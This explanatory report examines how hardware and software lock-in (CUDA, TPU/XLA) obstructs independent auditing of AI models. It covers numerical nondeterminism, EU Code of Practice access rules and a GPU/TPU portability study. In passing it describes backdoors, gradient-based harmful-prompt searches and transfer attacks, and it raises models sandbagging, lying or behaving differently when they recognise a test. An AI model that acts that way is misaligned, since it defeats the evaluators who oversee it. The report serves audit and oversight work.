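# Chip and software lock-in as a barrier to independent auditing of AI models

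## What an auditor runs, and the hardware and software underneath

In an independent audit of an AI model, a person or organization outside the company that developed the model tests or inspects it and reports the findings. Auditors may be academics, government institutes or specialist firms. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training. Producing a single word from them takes billions of multiplications and additions.

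Developers do that arithmetic on accelerators, chips built for neural networks, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Each family has its own supporting software, and Nvidia's dominates. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. They found signs of Nvidia training hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models and no sign of any chip for at least 40%. So at least two thirds of the models with any sign of the chip used showed signs of Nvidia hardware. An auditor with other chips or other software may be unable to run a model, or may get different answers from it. How often that happens and how much it matters depend partly on the auditor's goal.

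### Three audit jobs

One of an auditor's jobs is to reproduce reported results. If a developer publishes a model's score on a set of math problems, the auditor runs the same model on the same problems to check whether it gets the same score. Of the auditor's jobs, this one requires the closest match in conditions, because any difference in setup could explain a different score.

An auditor can also inspect the model's internals by reading activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, or gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the output. Both require access to the intermediate steps of the computation.

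The auditor may also want to run new tests, for instance to check whether a model will help plan a cyberattack. These tests require only sending the model text and reading its replies, but often a lot of text, so speed and price matter more than exactly matching the developer's setup.

An auditor can run new tests through a developer's online service without direct access to the chips. Inspecting the model's internals requires either the weights or a developer willing to run the tools. Limits on the access a developer grants are separate from hardware limits, though the two are easy to confuse when an audit fails.

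### From a prompt to a token

An auditor who wants to ask an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download, at what temperature water boils needs more than the weights file. That file holds named arrays of numbers. The instructions for combining them are in the model code, a separate program written in a framework, which is a programming library for neural networks, usually PyTorch or Google's JAX. The auditor also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into words or word fragments called tokens, and a chat template, which wraps the question in the markers and standing instructions used in the model's training.

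Small pieces of software such as templates can change a model's outputs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that the template for Meta's Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When their test runs crossed midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs only because the date had changed, a difference that a less careful tester would have attributed to the chips.

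An inference engine, such as the open-source vLLM or SGLang, loads the weights into the accelerator's memory and turns the question into tokens. The model code then converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through dozens of layers, where most of the computation is matrix multiplication. The model then outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the engine takes the token with the highest score; otherwise it draws one at random, favoring high scores. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

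When a layer of the model multiplies two matrices on an Nvidia GPU, the PyTorch code specifies little more than the operation. PyTorch passes it to a kernel, a small routine that performs one operation on one kind of chip. For matrix multiplication, the kernel usually comes from cuBLAS, a library within CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own GPUs.

Nvidia's engineers compiled that kernel in two steps, which the company's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes. A compiler first turns the source code into PTX, a set of instructions for an idealized Nvidia GPU. An assembler then turns the PTX into a binary for a particular generation of GPU. A binary compiled for an RTX A4000 will not load on the newer Hopper chips. But if the software also includes the PTX version, Nvidia's driver can compile it when the software runs, even for a GPU that came out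 years later. This largely solves the problem of moving code between generations of Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia's tools do not compile PTX for other companies' chips.

TPUs handle the multiplication differently. JAX records a whole function as one program in an intermediate language, StableHLO. The XLA compiler converts this into a second form, HLO, optimizes it and generates instructions for the TPU's matrix, vector and scalar units. *Google TPUs Series*, a set of online slides, describes the stages above HLO as concerned with portability and everything below it as specific to the chip. Google contrasts this with approaches in which engineers wait for hand-optimized kernel libraries to catch up with new research. Engineers can still write TPU kernels by hand in a language called Pallas. Either way, the TPU produces the same list of scores, and the engine picks a token from it.

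Ríos and colleagues list the corresponding tools as the Neuron SDK and its compiler neuronx-cc on Trainium, and the CANN platform, the MindSpore framework and the HCCL communication library on Ascend. Some frameworks run on more than one vendor's chips. JAX also runs on Trainium, as Google announced in *A Robust Open Ecosystem for All* (2024), and PyTorch runs on TPUs, most recently through the TorchTPU project, which Simpson (2026) describes in *Introducing TorchTPU*.

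### What is open and what is for sale

The chip, kernels, compiler, framework and inference engine form a stack. In both stacks, the upper layers are open source and the lowest ones are not.

| Layer | PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU | JAX on a TPU |
|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | vLLM, SGLang: open source | vLLM, SGLang: open source |
| Framework | PyTorch: open source | JAX: open source |
| Compiler | Nvidia's CUDA compiler: proprietary; Triton: open source | XLA: open source, except the part that generates TPU code |
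| Kernels | cuBLAS: proprietary; many others open source | Mostly generated by XLA; some written by hand in Pallas |
| Lowest software layer | CUDA driver: proprietary | libtpu: proprietary |
| Chip | On sale and for rent | For rent; on sale to some customers since 2026 |

Anyone can read and change the compiler for Triton, a language for writing kernels, but for Nvidia GPUs it generates PTX, which Nvidia's own software must then turn into a binary. XLA's openness is similarly limited. In *How to build for TPU ?*, a thread on XLA's public code repository from 2024 or earlier, a developer asked how to compile XLA for TPUs and learned that the TPU portion was not open source. Users get a prebuilt file, libtpu, instead.

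NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025), the license for the CUDA toolkit, permits developers to build applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs. It also forbids them to reverse engineer the toolkit's output to translate it for another company's platform. These terms cover Nvidia's tools, not a model's weights or its PyTorch code, so an auditor may still run the model on a rival chip with kernels written for that chip. Closed source doesn't by itself prevent an audit either, because both companies let users run the closed layers. But the auditor can't read those layers to find out why two machines give different results.

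Getting hold of the chip can be harder. Nvidia GPUs are on general sale, and many cloud companies rent them. For years the only way to use a TPU was to rent it from Google. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that Google first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers in the second quarter of 2026 and still keeps most of them to use or rent out itself. Few other companies rent out TPUs, and executives at the cloud companies Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave told The Information that they had no plans to adopt them soon. Amazon offers Trainium through its own cloud. Renting is good enough for most audits, but it is awkward for the auditor of a Google model if the only suitable machine belongs to Google.

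### Why the order of additions changes the answer

Even when a model runs perfectly well on two chips, its answers may differ, and the reason is rounding. Computers store most fractions and large numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. Near 100,000,000 that is enough to represent only every eighth whole number, so 99,999,999 is not available and the computer rounds it to 100,000,000. Consider the same three numbers, added in two orders:

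(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line the 1 disappears before it can count for anything.

Language models usually run in a coarser 16-bit format, bfloat16, which keeps only eight binary digits, so the order of addition can change the result even for ordinary numbers. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is too small to change the rounded result.

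A matrix multiplication consists of thousands of long sums. A kernel can work through a sum of 4,096 products in one pass, or split it into four runs of 1,024 and add the subtotals. The faster method depends on the GPU. Cooper and colleagues used software to search for the fastest kernel settings on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, and it chose the same settings for all three GPUs at only three of nine matrix sizes. The GPUs' tensor cores, which do most of the matrix work, also round internally in ways that Nvidia has not documented and that vary between generations.

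Researchers disagree somewhat about why the order of addition changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads, which would mean that the order depends on which thread finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) rejects that explanation for ordinary use of a model, because the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical bits every time. On a busy server, the batch size (the number of requests that the engine processes together) varies, and kernels add in a different order for different batch sizes. This second explanation seems right, and it is more hopeful for auditors because an engineer can fix a kernel's order of addition in advance.

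Most rounding differences don't affect a model's answer, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration, while under another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token changes, the model generates the rest of its answer from different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

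Fixing the random seed, a common precaution, does not help here. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the random draw of a token and has no effect on rounding.

Changing the GPU can change the text a model produces. Cooper and colleagues ran three small open-weight models on four sets of problems, using greedy decoding on three GPUs. The text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the set. All three GPUs are Nvidia's, so an auditor can have this problem even when using only CUDA.

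Differences in a model's text don't necessarily change its score. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On AIME 2024, a math competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. But that test has only 30 problems, so each one moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. An auditor can probably tolerate this variation when checking an average over a large test, but may not be able to when reproducing a particular dangerous answer word for word.

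Fixing the order in which a GPU adds numbers can remove these differences, but it slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers using kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, though in a separate speed test a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order across GPU models, by not using the tensor cores for the model's main multiplications. Differences between GPUs fell to zero in eleven of their twelve combinations of model and problem set, and to 0.08% in the other. Nobody has yet shown that this works across chips from different companies.

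### Lock-in and four ways it could obstruct an audit

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) defines portability as the ease with which code, data and models can transfer between types of hardware. For an audit, it makes sense to add that they must still work at a usable speed. Lock-in is the difficulty of moving a model or tool from one stack to another, when that difficulty is great enough to deter the move. It is a matter of degree, because enough engineers with enough time can move almost any model to almost any large accelerator, but auditors rarely have either.

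Lock-in could get in an auditor's way in four ways, each of which has a look-alike with nothing to do with chips.

1. The model will not run. The auditor's chip may lack a kernel for some operation, or the developer may have written a special kernel for one brand of GPU. Mince and colleagues measured failures of this kind function by function. If the developer never released the weights, however, the model won't run on any chip the auditor owns.

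2. The model runs, but too slowly or at too high a price. An operation without a well-tuned kernel can take many times longer than it should. Size alone also costs money: a model with 235 billion weights at 16 bits each fills 470 gigabytes, which means at least six 80-gigabyte accelerators whoever makes them. Only the extra cost of being on the wrong stack counts as lock-in.

3. The model runs but behaves differently. Rounding is one cause, and errors in a newly written kernel are another. A different chat template, answer-length limit or date can produce the same symptom, and an auditor has to rule these out before blaming the hardware.

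4. The inspection tools do not fit. Most such tools attach to a model at the level of the framework, usually PyTorch, and read values as they pass from one layer to the next. A model written in JAX offers them nothing to attach to. A compiler may also merge several operations into one, in which case the value the auditor wants never reaches memory at all. With access to outputs only, the auditor could not have used the tools on any stack.

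## The EU code of practice and what auditors ask for

Lock-in can only obstruct work that an auditor has permission to do, so before returning to chips, this section covers what developers have agreed to allow and what auditors have asked for.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 did not itself provide for outside audits, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. According to the Act's preamble, companies with the riskiest models should test them, either internally or independently. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), written by independent experts, goes further. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the Act.

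The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning models about as capable as the most advanced ones. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who chaired the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Several of the signatories, including Google and Amazon, design their own accelerators.

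### What the Code promises an evaluator

Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its model once the model is on the market. This access covers the most capable version on sale and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It also covers the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" model that the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The signatory may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The duty does not apply if the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment.

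The Code lists four ways to provide this access, to use "as appropriate". The developer can offer an API, an interface that lets the evaluator's programs send text to the model while it runs on the developer's machines. The evaluator can also visit the developer's premises or use hardware that the developer supplies. In both cases the evaluator gets a suitable chip but may have to make unfamiliar software work on it. Finally, the developer can publish the weights, but the evaluator must then find and pay for the accelerators to run them.

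Measure 3.5 mentions hardware as a means of delivering access, but it names no chip, framework or compiler. It also does not specify who has to get an evaluator's tools working on a machine the developer supplies.

Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code's glossary defines as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines best practice as the methods that developers of such models accept as best at the time. This is a little circular, because if companies all offer evaluators very little, they could help make that the accepted practice.

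A separate part of the Code covers evaluations for the full risk assessment that a company must complete before release. Appendix 3.5 calls for independent evaluators in these evaluations too, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company can't find anyone qualified. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Appendix 3.4 treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The company must also tell the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, what access and other resources its own testers and the outside testers received, so officials can check whether the outside testers had much less.

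The glossary comes closest to addressing lock-in when it defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, computational techniques and test conditions. It suggests several ways to show reproducibility, including giving the AI Office details of the "computational environment". A developer could do this by naming its chips, inference engine and numerical format. But this is only one of the suggestions, and the AI Office need not pass the details to an independent auditor. "Consistent" is also a looser standard than "identical", so an auditor whose average score moves by a point because of rounding could still count the result as reproduced.

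The Commission has stronger powers than any evaluator, and they also apply to companies that never signed the code. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check compliance when the company's documents are not enough or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That seems broad enough to cover an evaluation on the developer's own machines, or the model code and custom kernels needed to run the model elsewhere. Enforcement, including access to models, was to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

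### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues try to define "appropriate" access in practical terms. They classify access by how far into the model an evaluator can see, how much the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluator has. They use these criteria to set three access levels, which they match to the Code's three standards.

**AL1** is black-box access with minimal information, and they equate it with best practice. The evaluator can query the model before release, including helpful-only versions and checkpoints (copies saved during training), read the raw chain of thought, and switch the safety filters on and off. The developer also shares the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user's first message. They think this is enough to find obvious problems and may suit a minor update or a low-risk model.

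**AL2** is grey-box access with substantial information, which they call the state of the art. It adds log-probabilities, which show how likely each token was under the model, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples. The evaluator can also change how the model picks tokens and see how its safety filters respond.

Log-probabilities save a lot of sampling. Suppose a model would begin its answer with a particular token once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who sees only the text needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that token even once. With the log-probability, one query is enough to get the one-in-1,000 figure. Fine-tuning, by contrast, can bring out abilities that the model's safety training has hidden.

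**AL3** is white-box access with comprehensive information, beyond the current state of the art. The evaluator can read and change activations, compute gradients, and fine-tune with a custom loss function (the formula for error that training tries to reduce). This level is for evaluators who want to look inside the model for signs of lying or "sandbagging", which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers have done such work on open-weight models, but Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has tried it on a closed one.

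All three levels include at least 20 business days for evaluation, but in practice evaluators have had much less time. The paper's example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's 2025 model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with it before release. Chips did not cause this limit, but a short evaluation makes any technical problem worse. Three days spent adapting a tool to an unfamiliar stack would take up 15% of a 20-day evaluation and 60% of a five-day one.

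The taxonomy has no entry for chips, frameworks or computing, and none for engineers to help the evaluator. Computing is mentioned mostly in passing, as when Charnock and colleagues note that limits on the number of requests can leave an evaluator with too few samples for a statistically sound result. An evaluator could be granted full AL3 rights and still be unable to use them if the tools are built for PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU and the model runs in JAX on a TPU.

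### Is black-box access enough?

Auditors could mostly ignore lock-in if black-box tests were good enough. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that they aren't.

Part of their case is that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to a language model, so black-box evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They tend to miss failures that ordinary tests don't trigger, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only after a particular phrase. Gradients let an evaluator search more systematically. They show which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, so a program can make those changes, recompute the gradient and repeat.

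Casper and colleagues also object that a black-box evaluator can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the model may lack the information, its developer may have trained it to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the question. These cases carry different risks, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. Evaluators can also mislead themselves through their choice of questions, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw.

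Black-box access is enough to address some of this. An evaluator at AL1 can turn off the filters and query a helpful-only model, which helps considerably in telling whether a model lacks knowledge or is refusing to answer. An evaluator can also use a transfer attack, which involves developing a harmful prompt with gradients from an open-weight model, on any convenient chip, and then trying it on the closed model. Casper and colleagues count this among the techniques that need only queries. It avoids both the access and hardware problems, although a prompt that works on one model may fail on another.

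Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should get at least black-box access. They compare it to crash-testing a car, whereas access to the weights would be more like inspecting every component. Their main reason is that the alternatives can be less conclusive. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce models that behave quite differently, so studying any of these shows an auditor only what a model might do. Querying the finished model gives direct evidence about that model.

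Cen and Alur add that black-box tests are "model agnostic". A test that sends and reads text works on any system that accepts text, so an auditor can apply one standard test to many companies' models and keep using it when a company changes its architecture. Cen and Alur are referring to model design, but the same reasoning applies to the chips and software a model runs on. The test would still run if a developer moved a model from GPUs to TPUs. A white-box tool that relies on the names and layout of a model's layers lacks this advantage.

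Their other claim, that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behavior in practice, is too strong. It holds better for programs that score job applications, like those in their main case study of a New York City hiring law, than for a model that may recognize a test. Apollo raised this worry about Sonnet 4.5, whose low deception rate might have been partly due to its awareness that it was being evaluated. Examining the model's internals is one way to investigate that.

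The claim about faithfulness still has some merit where hardware is concerned. An auditor who uses the developer's service tests the model on hardware and software that the developer actually uses, but may get different text after downloading the weights and running them on a different GPU. Cooper and colleagues found such differences even among Nvidia's own chips. The black-box test is therefore probably better for checking what customers receive, even for an open-weight model.

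The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is "not always sufficient", and that it reveals nothing about a developer's intentions or working practices. They propose treating an audit as a statistical test. The auditor states a starting presumption, such as that the system is compliant, sets an acceptable rate of false alarms, and works out what evidence could overturn the presumption. If querying the system can't provide that evidence, the auditor has grounds to ask for more access. For the most dangerous capabilities, missing a problem is far worse than raising a false alarm, so this reasoning would often lead to the deeper access that Casper and colleagues want.

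Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model, including computing gradients and fine-tuning, but can't copy the weights. This permits every white-box technique they list. It matters for lock-in because the model stays on the developer's machines, so the auditor's methods have to work there.

### What auditors ask for

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine whole companies, not only their models, because a model can do harm inside a company without being released. They define four assurance levels. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best of current practice, and they recommend it for all leading developers. AAL-2 involves more private information and less reliance on the company's word, and they want the most advanced companies to reach it soon. They do not think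 AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

They ask for "deep, secure access" to model internals, training processes, governance records, staff and compute allocation, meaning how the company divides its computing among projects. They also count computing hardware as one of three sources of risk, along with digital systems and governance. They treat the hardware as something to inspect. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a company has used a lot of computing on a model it hasn't disclosed. This is a separate question from whether the auditor can run a program on the same machines.

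AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, aims more modestly to set "minimum operating conditions". According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires sufficient technical access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. It also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities, where relevant. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends fine-tuning access where a developer's customers can fine-tune the model. "Sufficient technical access" could include a working set of tools on the right chip, but a developer could as easily read it to mean an API key.

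In the United States, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Whether an audit needs access to chips depends on what it checks. Auditors can check that a company follows its own safety procedures mostly through documents and interviews, but to check its claims about how a model behaves, they need someone to supply computing power.

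*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) addresses computing most directly. It comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, and draws on three workshops and on consultations, with 39 experts in total. Google supported the work. The paper covers only closed models. It uses the AL1 to AL3 scale and adds a category for the computing infrastructure on which a model runs, which Charnock and colleagues left out. Partial access to the infrastructure, such as to server configuration, belongs to AL2. Full access to the infrastructure and its hardware specifications belongs to AL3.

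Hurel and colleagues treat this infrastructure as a security risk. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to eight problems, as low, medium or high. Infrastructure access rates high for stolen credentials and for access that outlasts the audit, which they consider hardest to detect and revoke on this layer. It rates medium for theft of the model, tampering, misuse to cause harm and accidental exposure, and low for jailbreaks (tricking a model out of its safety training) and for helping a rival rebuild the model.

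The matrix gives that last rating to the risk of revealing a model's hardware requirements. So by the taskforce's own assessment, an auditor who only wants to know which chip and software a developer uses is asking for something fairly safe. The serious risk comes from logging in to the machines. Companies may still consider the chip and software details sensitive. One of the report's examples of a rival gaining the knowledge to copy a model is the US prosecution of a former Google employee accused of stealing details of the hardware and software platform behind Google's AI supercomputers.

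The ratings are judgments by experts, who call them indicative, and few of the incidents they are based on involved auditors. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good reason to be careful with copies of weights, but it is weak evidence about the risk from an auditor who works under supervision on the developer's own machines.

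The report does not discuss frameworks, compilers or engineering help for evaluators, but the safeguards it recommends would make all three more important. It suggests secure enclaves (protected areas of a chip), environments from which nobody can export data, and API endpoints that allow only the agreed tests. In each case the model stays with the developer, so the auditor has to use the developer's chips and software. Auditors are therefore less likely to work with familiar chips and tools when a company is more worried about theft.

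The older paper by Casper and colleagues does cover engineering help, classing technical assistance as a form of "outside-the-box" access, alongside documentation, source code and training data. This seems right. A developer's engineer who knows how to extract an activation from a compiled TPU program may be more useful to an auditor than a formal right to every activation in the model.

These documents share several authors, so their support for deeper access is not fully independent. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the paper on access levels and *Frontier AI Auditing*. Conrad Stosz, the first-named author of AEF-1, also worked on *Frontier AI Auditing* and contributed to the RUSI taskforce. Markus Anderljung contributed to both of those projects and was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code's safety chapter. They know the field well. If they have paid little attention to chips and frameworks,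 the problem may be small, or few of them may yet have had the access that would expose it. The second explanation is at least plausible, because no outsiders have done a white-box audit of a closed model.

### Which tasks depend on the developer's stack

The table below lists common audit tasks and the access they need, based on Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues. The entries in the last two columns depend mainly on where the weights are.

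| Audit task | Access needed | Who supplies the computing | Must the auditor's own code run on the developer's stack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a set of test questions, or look for harmful replies by hand | Black-box (AL1) | Developer | No |
| Repeat a score that the developer reported | Black-box, with the same model version and settings | Developer | No |
| Read the probabilities of tokens | Grey-box (AL2) | Developer | No |
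| Fine-tune on the auditor's examples | Fine-tuning service (AL2) | Developer | No, the auditor uploads data |
| Fine-tune with the auditor's own loss function | White-box (AL3) | Developer if the model is closed, auditor if it is open-weight | Usually yes if closed, no if open-weight |
| Search for harmful prompts with gradients | White-box (AL3) | Same as above | Usually yes if closed, no if open-weight |
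| Read or change activations | White-box (AL3) | Same as above | Usually yes if closed, no if open-weight |
| Run the model without the developer's involvement | A copy of the weights | Auditor | No, but the model must run on the auditor's stack |
| Review training data, records and internal test results | Outside-the-box | Little needed | No |

Most of what auditors of closed models do today is in the first few rows, where the developer's choice of chip hardly affects them. They depend on the developer in other ways, such as needing it to keep the old model version available and disclose the settings so they can repeat a score. A developer can fail to do either, whatever chips it uses.

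Lock-in affects white-box tasks on closed models, because the auditor usually needs to run code on the developer's stack. A developer can remove that need by building an interface that returns activations or gradients on request, in a standard format that the auditor can analyze on any computer. Charnock and colleagues point out that an API can offer some white-box tools without giving the auditor the weights. But the interface will return only what its designers planned for, and an auditor often doesn't know in advance which measurement will matter.

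Alternatively, the developer's staff can run the auditor's analysis or lend the auditor the developer's internal tools, which already work on its stack. This may be the quickest solution in a five-day evaluation, but it requires trusting the developer's software to report accurately on the developer's own model. Auditors are supposed to rely less on such trust at the higher assurance levels.

An auditor of an open-weight model needs nobody's permission and can choose any stack within budget. That leaves the engineering question of whether the model and the tools for studying it will run properly on the chips the auditor can get.

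## The 2023 test of moving framework functions between GPUs and TPUs

In 2023, Mince and colleagues, from MIT and the research lab Cohere for AI, tested how well frameworks move between GPUs and TPUs. They knew of no earlier attempt to measure this for any types of chip, and their study is still the main measurement for GPUs and TPUs. Nearly half of the PyTorch functions they tested failed at least partly on a TPU, while almost all the JAX functions worked on both chips.

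### How the test worked

A framework offers thousands of functions, which do anything from adding two lists of numbers to running a whole layer of a model. The researchers listed 2,898 in PyTorch, 1,091 in JAX and 2,718 in TensorFlow, an older Google framework. They ranked each framework's functions by how often they appeared in a large collection of Python files from GitHub. They took the 20 most used, plus five at random from each tenth of the ranking. After dropping duplicates and functions they couldn't sensibly test, they had 63 for PyTorch, 63 for JAX and 65 for TensorFlow.

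The frameworks' developers had already written tests for most of these functions. Mince and colleagues adapted the tests to run only on the chip being tested, mainly a T4 (a small Nvidia GPU) or a v3-8 TPU. They recorded a complete failure if a function didn't run at all and a partial failure if it failed only some of its tests. They stopped any test that ran longer than 15 minutes and counted it as a failure. They timed each test three times on each chip and averaged the results.

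The 2023 test covered individual functions instead of whole models because a program stops at the first function that fails, leaving the later ones untested. Engineers also give popular models the most attention, so testing only those would make a framework look more portable than it is. This is a sensible way to measure a framework, but an auditor usually wants to run one particular model, often a popular one.

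### Which functions failed

| Framework | Functions tested | Failures on the GPU | Failures on the TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 63 | 5 (8%): 2 partial, 3 complete | 28 (44%): 17 partial, 11 complete |
| TensorFlow | 65 | 14 (22%): 5 partial, 9 complete | 19 (29%): 10 partial, 9 complete |
| JAX | 63 | 1 (2%): complete | 2 (3%): both complete |

(The paper also lists 36 passes for PyTorch on the TPU, which would make 64 functions, so one of its counts is off by one.)

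TensorFlow's 22% failure rate on GPUs shows that code can fail for reasons other than being on the wrong chip. Some functions have no accelerator version for certain inputs, or none at all. The increase in failures from GPUs to TPUs is therefore more informative than the rate on either chip alone. PyTorch had by far the largest increase, from five failures to 28.

The 44% probably overstates the trouble for an auditor. A function that fails one of its tests may still do everything a particular tool needs. Only 11 of the 63 PyTorch functions, or 17%, wouldn't run on the TPU at all.

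The most common cause of failure was a missing implementation for the chip. More than 30% of PyTorch's failures involved number formats. For example, PyTorch could label numbers on a TPU as 64-bit while storing them as 32-bit. About a fifth of the TPU failures in both PyTorch and TensorFlow came from the TPU's use of bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose low precision made results miss the tests' accuracy targets. These failures may not matter to someone running a language model, since language models usually use bfloat16.

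Mince and colleagues expected popular functions to work more often, but on TPUs 46% of the most used PyTorch functions failed, against 44% overall. On GPUs, none of the popular PyTorch functions failed. The small sample weakens the TPU comparison. Fifty of the 63 functions came from the random sample, leaving only 13 in the popular group, so 46% must mean six failures, and five would have made the rate 38%. Still, an auditor could not assume that common functions would work on a TPU.

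Newer Nvidia hardware made almost no difference. PyTorch's failure rates were the same on the T4 and the much more powerful A100, which suggests that the gaps were in the software.

### How much of the slowdown was compile time?

The researchers could compare speeds for 43 PyTorch functions, and all 43 were slower on the TPU. The median slowdown was about 97 times, and 35 functions (81.4%) were more than ten times slower. The largest slowdown was for torch.argsort, which finds the order that would sort a list. It took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long.

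These figures almost certainly include compile time. On a GPU, PyTorch normally sends each operation to a kernel immediately. On TPUs, the study's version of PyTorch relied on a separate library, PyTorch/XLA, which records operations and delays running them. The mark_step command makes the library compile the recorded operations and then run them (PyTorch, 2022). Mince and colleagues used this command just before stopping the clock, and they describe no untimed warm-up run to complete compilation beforehand.

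Timing a function's first run can greatly overstate its running time because the first run includes compilation. In an example from JAX's documentation, compiling a function for a GPU takes 193 milliseconds and each later run takes less than half a millisecond. Averaging the first three runs would give about 65 milliseconds, more than 130 times the true running time.

The TPU timings may also leave out some of the work. PyTorch's *Eager Mode + Compile API* equates mark_step with the newer torch_xla.sync, and PyTorch's timing guide warns that torch_xla.sync does not wait for the chip to finish by default. The study's command for GPUs does wait. So for many functions, the study may be comparing the GPU's running time with the TPU's setup time.

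The individual results fit this explanation, since a fixed setup cost would slow small jobs proportionally more than large ones. A function that only checks whether two arrays have the same shape, which takes almost no arithmetic, was 279 times slower on the TPU. Only three of the 43 functions took more than ten milliseconds on the GPU, and their slowdowns were much smaller. A two-dimensional convolution, a standard operation in image models, took 1.5 times as long on the TPU, and a transformer, the design behind most language models, took 14 times as long.

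The JAX timings have a similar problem. Of the 61 JAX functions timed, 91.8% ran at least as fast on the TPU as on the GPU. But JAX compiles its built-in functions too, for both chips. Its sum function took 63 milliseconds on the GPU, while PyTorch's took 0.084 milliseconds on the same type of GPU. The two tests used different inputs, but compilation is the most likely reason for such a large gap. Some of the TPU's apparent advantage could therefore come from faster compilation on its host computer.

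Mince and colleagues acknowledge that short tests differ from normal training, where a program runs for a long time. An auditor who sends 10,000 prompts through a model may need to compile it only once, in which case even a minute of compilation would hardly matter.

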